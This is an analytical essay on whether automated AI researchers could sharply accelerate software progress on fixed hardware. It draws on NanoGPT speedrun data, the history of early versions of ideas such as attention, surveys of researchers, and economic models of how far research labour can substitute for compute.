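Forethought tries to estimate today's stock by asking how far AI software is from the best that is physically possible. It assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A human brain is estimated to use about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by a factor of about 10,000, though the factor could be anywhere from 100 to a million. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might cut it by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion.

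Together these give a factor between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶, which Forethought equates to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of software and computing power combined. Forethought calls much of this guesswork and acknowledges that the gains would far exceed anything on record. The largest past gain it mentions is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level. The estimate also includes any method that could run on the chips, even ones researchers might never discover with only the experiments those chips can support.

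### Has the stock grown or shrunk?

People who expect a large speedup can argue that the stock has grown because computing power has increased quickly. If training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, they become about 20,000 times larger in seven years. Researchers have had little time at each new scale, so they have probably taken the most obvious improvements and moved on. Hippke makes a similar projection from chess, guessing that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better than present ones do, which assumes that the stock refills.

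Sceptics can reply that far more people are now looking for ideas. In the four-idea example, a research community working 1.67 times as fast as normal would have used up all four ideas by 2012, which would not have required enormous growth in the field.

Karpathy's recollections fit this view. Willison quotes him as saying that around 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. Now, he says, he would know exactly what to do with it and would ask for more. Still, there could be many undiscovered good ideas for using present computers, even if researchers also have good uses for bigger ones.

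Sceptics can also point out that much of the new supply of easy improvements came from new hardware. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the efficiency of training to a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI, using a different method, found a doubling every 9 months. Forethought suggests that the faster figure may include easy improvements that became available at each new scale of hardware. A company with fixed hardware would not get these, so Forethought multiplies its estimate of the returns to research by nine-sixteenths, the ratio of the two doubling times.

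Partial automation could further shrink the stock of easy improvements. Forethought warns that if full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, earlier AI systems may already have made it 10 times as fast and found the easiest improvements.

### Evidence that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence on such questions. Christiano proposed a suitable one for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). It consists of two matches between an old program and a new one:

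1. The old program runs on the hardware of its own time. How little computing does the new program need to beat it?
2. The new program runs on the hardware of its own time. How much computing does the old program need to beat it?

The first match measures the stock of improvements that existed then, meaning those that would have worked on the old machines. The second also includes improvements from fitting the software to bigger computers. Christiano gives a hypothetical example in which the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old one needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Here the old stock accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger machines accounts for another factor of 100.

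Christiano wanted the first number because it is the one that matters for predicting what a massive increase in software research would achieve. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. Hippke had already done much of the first half, and Christiano said he would have paid more if the work had included old programs on new hardware. One commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to AI in general because chess programs improved by slowly accumulating small tricks.

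The same test would work for language models. Researchers could take methods from 2018, 2022 and 2026 and measure how much each set improves on the one before it, using only hardware from the earlier year. If the improvement kept growing, the stock would probably be growing too.

The closest evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest's 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement on the same hardware.

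Most of this improvement came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to existing ideas that contributors had changed significantly, and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Only one of the first 20 records depended on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. As fewer ready-made ideas remained, progress slowed from a 15-fold drop in training time in the first eight months to about a twofold drop in the next fourteen.

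Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), uses the contest's gain as a stand-in for all the progress on models like GPT-2 since 2019, or about 1.6-fold a year. The contestants made the same gain in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year, because other people had already done much of the research. Anyone who saw only the first eight months could easily have mistaken gains from this backlog of research for a new rate of progress.

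The contest also produced some evidence of a large stock. Its one early invention was Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The original 45-minute run took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. At the same 40%, the eight-chip machine that Google's researchers used to test the transformer in 2017 could have done it in about three days. People could therefore have tested Muon on a single machine in 2017, but it arrived about seven years later, in 2024, after a period when the field was growing rapidly.

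A pause in progress is also weak evidence that the ideas have run out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. Contributors had applied many optimisations by then, but the record fell by another 20% in three months, and many of the new improvements had not yet been published elsewhere. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks efficiency could first improve by several more factors of ten, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the network's design.

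In April 2026, METR noted that nobody had published results from running AI agents at scale on such a task. A month later, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a two-week experiment in which AI agents carried out about 10,000 training runs. They worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and related settings. The agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps by only 60 steps, or 2%. That is a small improvement for so many runs, though the narrow rules excluded most of the changes that might have produced a large one.

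Progress has been much faster on a problem that fewer people have studied. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes a similar contest to train a small network that makes predictions from tables of data. Contributors cut the training time on one chip from 74 minutes to 0.92 minutes, an 81-fold improvement. Some of this may reflect an inefficient starting point or techniques borrowed from language modelling. Even so, a company with fixed hardware might gain more by assigning its automated researchers to neglected problems than to well-studied ones.

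## Why ideas came late and whether more researchers would have found them sooner

Whether a larger workforce could quickly find the remaining ideas depends on why people have not found them yet. The inference from history assumes that past delays came mainly from missing insight (step 2), and that more, faster or better researchers would have supplied it sooner (step 3). But language models could also have come late because nobody knew they were worth the money, there was too little training text, the tools were poor, or computing was expensive. Extra researchers would have helped with some of these problems much more than others.

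### What the early researchers lacked

Dynomight contrasts GPT-2 with the Moon landing. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the Moon, engineers already knew the physics of getting there and what it would take to keep people alive. Everyone could also see that success would be a great achievement, so the government could justify an enormous investment in a distant goal. Language modellers in 2000 didn't really know how to improve their models, what it would cost, how long it would take, or how good the models would become. They took small steps, and each promising result attracted a few more people and a little more money for computers.

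A larger field would probably have produced some of those promising results sooner. But somebody would still have had to pay for the large experiments, and the small ones were not very persuasive because language models were still poor in 2012. Dynomight thinks the uncertainty started to decrease around 2018, helped by scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. If uncertainty about the goal caused much of GPT-2's delay, that cause is now much weaker, and the delay is weaker evidence of how many ideas researchers are missing today.

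The shortage of text is a separate problem. MIT FutureTech argues that today's huge text collections could not have existed without decades of hardware progress, because they required an internet and millions of people with cheap computers to write on it. Scanning library books would not have avoided the problem, since the software that recognises printed letters is a form of AI that improves with computing power. In 1988, IBM built the Candide translation system using the digitised proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The proceedings contained just enough text for an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it.

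Researchers could have worked harder to collect the text that existed, but they could not have made millions of people write more of it. The shortage of text is a strong explanation for why nobody built GPT-2 in 1988. It is a weaker explanation for 2005, when the web was already large, though picking out the good writing would have been hard without Reddit users' votes.

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy emphasises tools. He writes that LeCun in 1989 would have easily recognised the design and training method of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2012, engineers had made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and Nvidia had written CUDA, which lets programmers use graphics chips for general calculations. Google Image Search had supplied the first labels for the training images, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had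 cleaned up those labels. Karpathy describes the work of AlexNet's creators as the "final assembly".

Karpathy asks what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and can't think of any single thing. His best answer is to support the large organisations that gradually improve hardware and software for everyone else. A reader gives the steam engine as a similar example. James Watt's improved engine lost pressure because the piston fitted its cylinder badly, until John Wilkinson applied a technique for boring cannon to the engine's cylinders.

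People also make the tools, so more workers could still help a lot when tools are scarce, depending on which workers they are. Ten times as many neural-network researchers in 1995 could have labelled more images and written better software, but they could not have made the chips faster. Similarly, an automated AI company's AI staff could write software very quickly but would still need factories to make chips. Karpathy's replay of LeCun's 1989 network also suggests that a lack of tools was not the only limit, since researchers in 1989 still had useful ideas left to find.

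MIT FutureTech makes the strongest claim about computing power, arguing that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for the past seventy years. It notes that Frank Rosenblatt was already discussing deep networks in 1962. It also quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who reviewed thirty years of neural-network research in 1990 and wrote that the speed of computers kept the networks "relatively small". Their account is useful evidence because they were describing their own field at the time, without knowing how it would develop.

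On this account, more computing power would also have brought the missing ideas sooner. It would have shown researchers which directions were promising, given them more reason to design methods that use a lot of computing power, and led to results that attracted more people and money. This is almost the same feedback loop as Dynomight's.

But researchers who lacked computing power may also have lacked ideas they needed. The networks of 1990 could have been both too small and badly designed, much as the old SAT solvers needed both better methods and a faster computer to solve nearly every problem.

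### Ideas that people found early

Early versions of ideas that caught on later are some of the best evidence about what was missing. If people had already thought of an idea and nothing came of it, the field must have lacked something besides the idea. One example is backpropagation, which works out how much each number inside a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It came into general use in AI in the mid-1980s, but MIT FutureTech notes that people had discovered and discussed early versions many times before then.

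The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the most ambitious claims of this kind. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that his group in Munich had worked out most of the building blocks of modern AI within a few months in 1991. In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier accepts many of his claims but gives more credit to the people who later made the ideas work.

| Idea | Early version | Famous later version | Gap |
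|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fast weight programmers, March 1991 | Transformer, 2017 | 26 years |
| Residual connections, which let training signals pass through many layers without fading | Sepp Hochreiter's thesis, June 1991 | ResNet, December 2015 | 24 years |
| Adversarial training, in which two networks compete | Paper of August 1991 | Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | 23 years |

The link to the transformer is mathematically precise. For each word, attention uses three lists of numbers: a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. To process a word, the network compares its query with the keys of the other words and adds up their values, giving more weight to the ones that match well. In the simplest version, this sum can be rearranged:

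v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The left side is attention, which processes the words one at a time. On the right side, the network stores all the words in a single grid of numbers, then applies the grid to the query. Schmidhuber's 1991 system did the calculation on the right. Its slow network learned to write the grid, which served as the weights of a second, fast network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber described the equivalence in a 2021 paper.

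The 2017 transformer had several things that this version lacked. According to akmaier, its designers combined scaled attention with several attention calculations run in parallel, information about word order, normalisation, a training recipe and a layout that suited the available chips. They also showed that the combination worked on real collections of text.

People who think computing power was the constraint can point out that a small group of very good researchers had the core calculation 26 years early, and the field hardly advanced. Schmidhuber himself says that computing was millions of times more expensive in 1991. This episode is about as close as history comes to a test of step 3, and it suggests that better researchers can find ideas long before the hardware is powerful enough to use them, and still achieve little.

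People who think insight was the constraint can reply that other parts of the transformer, such as normalisation and a way of representing word order, needed ideas as well as chips. A larger field might have put all the parts together in ten years instead of 26, because one group in Munich could hardly have followed up all of its own ideas at once.

A third possibility is that the field overlooked ideas it already had. If so, it had too few people reading, testing and combining them, and automated researchers who could read every published paper might do that work very well. The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this possibility, since most of its gains came from techniques already published.

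Lists of early versions also make it look as though the field knew more than it did. We can find the important reports of 1991 because we know which ideas eventually worked. A researcher at the time would have seen them among many other reports, most of which led nowhere.

Repeated discovery also limits how much time extra researchers could have saved. Suppose people independently found an idea four times in twenty years, or once every five years on average. With ten times as many people, someone would have found it every six months on average, so the first discovery would have come about four and a half years sooner. But if the idea then went unused for another fifteen years, waiting for someone to think of it didn't cause that delay.

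The length of the delay also depends on which early version we count from. The transformer appeared in 2017. That was 26 years late if we count from 1991, but at most three years late if we count from 2014, when translation researchers added attention to recurrent networks. Residual connections have a similar history. They had worked in recurrent networks since 1997, and then two successful designs for very deep image networks, Highway Networks and ResNet, appeared within seven months of each other in 2015.

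Such a burst after a long gap could mean that cheaper chips and larger datasets had just made the idea worthwhile, or that one success led other researchers to try similar ideas, especially since ResNet is a simplified form of a Highway Network. The early versions do show that the strong form of step 2 is too simple, because the field had more of the necessary insight than the dates of the famous papers suggest. They don't show how quickly more researchers would have found the rest.

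### More, faster or better researchers

Adding researchers lets a field try more things at once, though some researchers will duplicate each other's work. Making researchers faster also speeds up work in which each step depends on the one before. Better researchers make better choices about what to try, which matters a lot when a field has hundreds of possible directions and each experiment is expensive.

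Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Coming up with new ideas and choosing research directions took relatively little of their dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity. If that is typical, many more hours of ordinary research might produce only a few more good ideas, and the quality of the researchers would matter more than their number.

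The best-known estimate of how much quality matters comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supplied the takeoff estimates for the *AI 2027* scenario. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Before they saw the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4.

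The survey is informal and covers only eight friends. Its question also describes an unrealistic company, since a real one already has some of its best people and usually lets them make the important decisions. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that a few excellent researchers might matter a lot, while many more might add much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by assuming that a real company starts halfway between the two extremes. They therefore reduce the factor to 2.5, which is the halfway point when multiplying, because 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

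They combine this with guesses about speed and number, for a company that replaces its human staff with AI researchers.

| Change to the researchers | Estimated effect on the pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| They work 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are also 30 times as many | 3 times (range 1.5 to 6) |
| They are all as good as the company's best | 2.5 times (range 1.25 to 5) |
| They are less varied, so they share blind spots | 0.28 to 0.95 times |

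The first three factors multiply to about 52, and the loss of variety roughly halves this to a total of 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The speed factor is far below 30 because experiments would not run faster.

The guess about numbers implies very weak returns to headcount. If 30 times as many researchers make progress only 3 times as fast, progress rises roughly with headcount to the power 0.32, since 30^0.32 ≈ 3. Greenblatt and Lifland make a similar assumption for large workforces, using a power of 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 employees, compared with 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000. On these figures, the fiftyfold increase speeds up progress about as much as the fivefold one.

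Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore rely heavily on AI systems choosing better experiments. Without this, they say, an automated company would run into sharply diminishing returns because of its limited hardware. They think AI systems could become at least a thousand times better at choosing experiments than the best humans, because they see no sign that returns to skill fall off at the top of the human range. This extrapolates far beyond a survey in which the best researchers were about three times better than the median at this task.

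Another set of interviews, for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, covered the number and speed of researchers but not their quality. Interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while computing power grew at its usual rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress, with a geometric mean of about 5. When the same people estimated each benefit separately, the product of their estimates was about 14. Their answers evidently depended a good deal on how the interviewers divided the question.

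None of these surveys covers the past. The respondents were thinking about companies with a lot of computing power and a clear idea of what to work on. In 2005, a better researcher might have had to choose to work on language models when almost nobody saw a reason to. A survey about running today's experiments more effectively can't measure how much such judgment would have helped.

### How long the wait would have been

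A simple example shows how much depends on the returns to headcount. Suppose that an idea is already feasible, and that all it needs is for somebody to think of it. The chance of finding it is the same every month, and at the present size of the field the expected wait is ten years. Now suppose that the field has 100 times as many researchers, and that the rate of discovery rises with headcount to the power *a*:

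expected wait = 10 years ÷ 100ᵃ

| Power *a* | Increase in the rate of discovery | Expected wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 0.1 years | 9.9 years |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1 year | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

A power of 1 means that each new researcher is as useful as the ones before, as if each had an independent chance of finding the idea. Lower powers allow for duplicated work, the difficulty of coordinating a large group, and the likelihood that the most suitable people were already in the field.

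The time saved hardly changes from row to row, but the rate of discovery varies by a factor of 25. Even if we knew that a field a hundred times larger would have found the transformer seven or more years sooner, we wouldn't know whether such a field makes discoveries four times or a hundred times as fast.

Luck also affects how long a field waits for an idea. If the expected wait is ten years, there is still about a 10% chance that the idea arrives in the first year and a 14% chance that it takes more than twenty. If GPT-2's thirteen-year delay had been the wait for a single idea, the expected wait could have been anywhere from about 4 to 250 years. Across that range, thirteen years would be in neither the shortest 5% of possible waits nor the longest 5%.

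The example also assumes that the whole delay was spent searching for the idea. Suppose instead that the search took only four of the ten years, and that for the other six nobody would pay for the necessary experiments. With a power of 0.3, a field a hundred times larger would cut the search to one year and the total to seven. With a power of 1, the total would be just over six years. The whole process would be only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, so in this case the cause of the delay matters much more than the returns to headcount.

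Adding researchers doesn't help if none of them can find the idea. The language model that never rediscovered Huffman coding may have been unable to find it. Better researchers can find ideas that no number of weaker ones could, and the formula above leaves this out.

### A field that lacks one idea

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the most extreme version of an idea-limited field. He believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every area. He does not defend this belief in the post. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns in a way similar to the human brain.

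Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He considers it the main source of human intelligence and describes it as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and our brains had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

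He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system of this kind. If so, suitable hardware is already in homes all over the world, and the missing idea is almost the only thing holding the technology back.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence once it does anything impressive. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap. The forecast behind that scenario describes a workforce equivalent to 50,000 AI researchers, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans, which comes to 1.5 million person-years of work a year.

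One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful idea. Byrnes attributes this kind of argument to Paul Christiano and accepts part of it. He agrees that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier, but he gives several examples that he thinks did, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

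Suitcases and baseball bats are weak comparisons, because few people were trying hard to improve them, whereas companies spend billions on AI. Byrnes has better examples in mathematics and statistics. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and he points out that the proof need not be long or complicated. He also says researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

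He considers the cortex his strongest reply, since it shows that at least one powerful learning method exists that nobody understands. But evolution found that method through an immensely long search, and human researchers might need a long search too.

Another objection, which Byrnes also associates with Christiano, is that progress after the breakthrough would be gradual. AI systems have advantages over people, such as running faster and making copies of themselves. Developers could use these advantages early to make up for weaknesses in a system that was not yet as capable as a person. Useful but limited systems would then appear well before superintelligent ones.

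Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the new AI do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Language models have improved through a long series of changes, but in a note added in July 2026 he argues that people exaggerate this pattern, and that the real part of it comes from the models' dependence on data and computing power. His failure to think of an obstacle is fairly weak evidence that none exists, though, since nobody yet knows how the new method would work.

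Byrnes's argument supports step 2 of the inference from history but gives little support to step 3. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's learning method without success. If such a large effort has missed a simple idea, adding ordinary researchers may bring its discovery forward only slightly. He also expects language models to help with the search in roughly the way that search engines and programming libraries do, without becoming independent researchers.

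If he is wrong about that, automated researchers could greatly shorten the wait for the breakthrough. He guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. If almost all of that time is spent searching for the idea, and a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries four times as fast, the wait falls to about 1.3 to 6.3 years.

After the breakthrough, a huge workforce would have little left to do. The automated researchers in *AI 2027* could do 30 person-years of work in about ten minutes, but Byrnes expects each training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

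## How far researchers can replace computing power

After the breakthrough that Byrnes imagines, computing power would be almost the only thing holding AI researchers back. Most research is limited more evenly by computing power and labour. Researchers with many chips and little time can run a lot of rough experiments and keep whatever works. Those with few chips and plenty of time can plan each experiment carefully, try it on a small model first and stop it early if it looks hopeless. Both groups might find the same idea, but the second would use less computing power and more labour.

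Researchers can replace computing power only up to a point, because someone eventually has to test an idea by running it. A field that needs both is therefore rarely limited only by ideas or only by computing power. How much faster it would move with 10% more researchers, or with 10% more chips, depends on its current mix of the two.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe such exchanges with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

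Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour. Each is a multiple of its present value, so all three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts compared with labour. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other.

If ρ is 1, researchers and chips are interchangeable, and the pace is a weighted average of the two. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). Extra labour then always helps, but less and less. When α is 0.5, for example, a company needs a hundred times as much labour to go ten times as fast. As ρ becomes very negative, the pace approaches whichever of K and L is smaller, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

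Any negative ρ produces a ceiling. Suppose a company keeps its compute at K = 1 and adds labour without limit. When ρ is −0.2, L^ρ is the same as 1 ÷ L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term disappears, leaving

highest possible pace = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. The table gives the pace for several values of ρ, with compute fixed and α at 0.5.

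| Increase in research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 5.3 | 15 | 23 | 100 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | 102 | no ceiling |

Which column is right hardly matters with ten times as much labour, but it matters more than almost anything else with ten thousand times as much.

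A field can also change from idea-limited to compute-limited, or the reverse, while ρ stays the same. With ρ at −0.4, 1% more labour speeds up today's research by 0.5%. That gain would rise to 0.86% if each researcher had a hundred times as much compute, making the field look idea-limited, and fall to 0.14% if each had a hundredth as much, making it look compute-limited. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that returns to headcount weaken as a company grows, which fits this pattern, although duplicated work would also weaken those returns.

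Davidson treats α as less important than ρ and assumes 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. If companies spend efficiently, α should equal compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

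Automated researchers also use some of the compute. If they take a fifth of a company's chips, as in Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary company, and the experiments get the rest, every ceiling falls by a fifth. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The comparison with manufacturing

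Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when this argument began, so people borrowed estimates from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between workers and equipment. This elasticity, σ, is another way to express ρ:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

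An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argued that such a value would make a software intelligence explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI gave manufacturing only as an example and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

Davidson is not sure how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure. In his reconstruction, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace, and it would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. He has heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

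He thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Economists also chose the formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of six, but not to expect a higher one, since labour could just as well be less useful at extreme ratios than the formula predicts.

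Davidson also points out that substitution tends to be easier in the long run. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its owners can find ways to make better use of the extra workers. The economist Charles Jones used this idea to explain why ρ seems close to zero over long periods. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once.

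They could certainly rewrite software that quickly. But if they had to run experiments to find out which new ways of working were effective, they would need the same scarce chips. Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute completely. He says this would not be feasible in practice. It would also require far more computing than running the experiment normally, because the AI researchers run on chips.

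Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson expects smarter workers to matter a great deal in research and cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey in support.

However, better workers can still speed up research only to a limited extent. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that people or machines perform. His model has a parameter, similar to ρ, that measures how badly a weak task holds back the others. He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found a value of about −1 for the median field. At that value, if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a third of research spending, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. He notes that computers can already do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime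 by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

Jones thinks superintelligent machines could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. AI research lies somewhere between, because much of its work is in software but much of its spending goes to experiments. Jones's estimate of −1 is an indirect guide to how well people and chips can substitute for each other, because it comes from differences among the people on research teams.

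Davidson also replies that AI can improve in many ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, generate better training data, or write better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Each of these methods has its own ρ, and a company with abundant labour would choose the method with the most favourable one.

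Cunningham and colleagues show how such a choice could produce only a short spurt of progress. Suppose running a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Once they have cut most of the cost of that process, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other, so further work barely helps. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's full speed, using the rest can at most double the program's speed. The easy improvements could still provide a lot of progress before they ran out, but they would not remove the limit on the rest.

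Davidson gives considerable weight to a more direct judgment, which he formed after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". With that labour, researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and generate much better ideas. He thinks a washing-machine factory offers far less room for such improvement. If α is 0.5, his judgment rules out values of ρ below about −0.3 and casts doubt on those below −0.2.

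This is reasonable, but it means his estimate of ρ comes partly from an opinion about the maximum speedup, which people wanted to use ρ to predict. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low maximum.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. He says the choice within that range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That seems too generous, because the formula already gives a pace of 10 at one end and 32 at the other when labour has grown a thousandfold. He puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40%. (Effective training compute counts better software as if it were extra computing power.)

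### Whether experiments have to be large

Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, which treats compute itself as the scarce input. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so the pace doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling would rise as the software improved.

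A sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a given ability soon stop being useful. Many changes help small models but not large ones, so the useful experiments might be those close in size to the biggest training runs. Suppose each one has to use 1% of the company's compute. The company can then run a hundred at a time, and better software does not change that number, because the company also uses it to train a more capable model.

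Davidson replies that researchers might draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. He also points to the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. He argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were a true bottleneck, but it did not.

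Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by 18 to 34% a year.

This is strong evidence against the extreme view that each improvement needs a fixed number of huge experiments. Companies were hiring quickly over the same period, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments, but only if labour can replace large experiments to some extent. The evidence against a moderate bottleneck is weaker. World totals may also mislead, since leading companies could have kept their own number of large experiments steady by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. If part of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs, researchers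 may have slowed down without anyone noticing.

### What four companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research from how companies respond to changes in prices. Computing has become much cheaper over time relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying far more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, compute per researcher rises by σ%.

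There is a ceiling when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), but not when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive). Whitfill and Wu studied data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 yearly observations, but the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25.

The calculation has two versions. In the raw-compute version, research needs labour and computing power, and any computing power will do. In the frontier version, research needs labour and near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute used for training, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can learn from smaller runs.

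| | σ, raw-compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. Chips and researchers would then replace each other easily, and progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, as long as the difficulty of finding new ideas did not rise too quickly.

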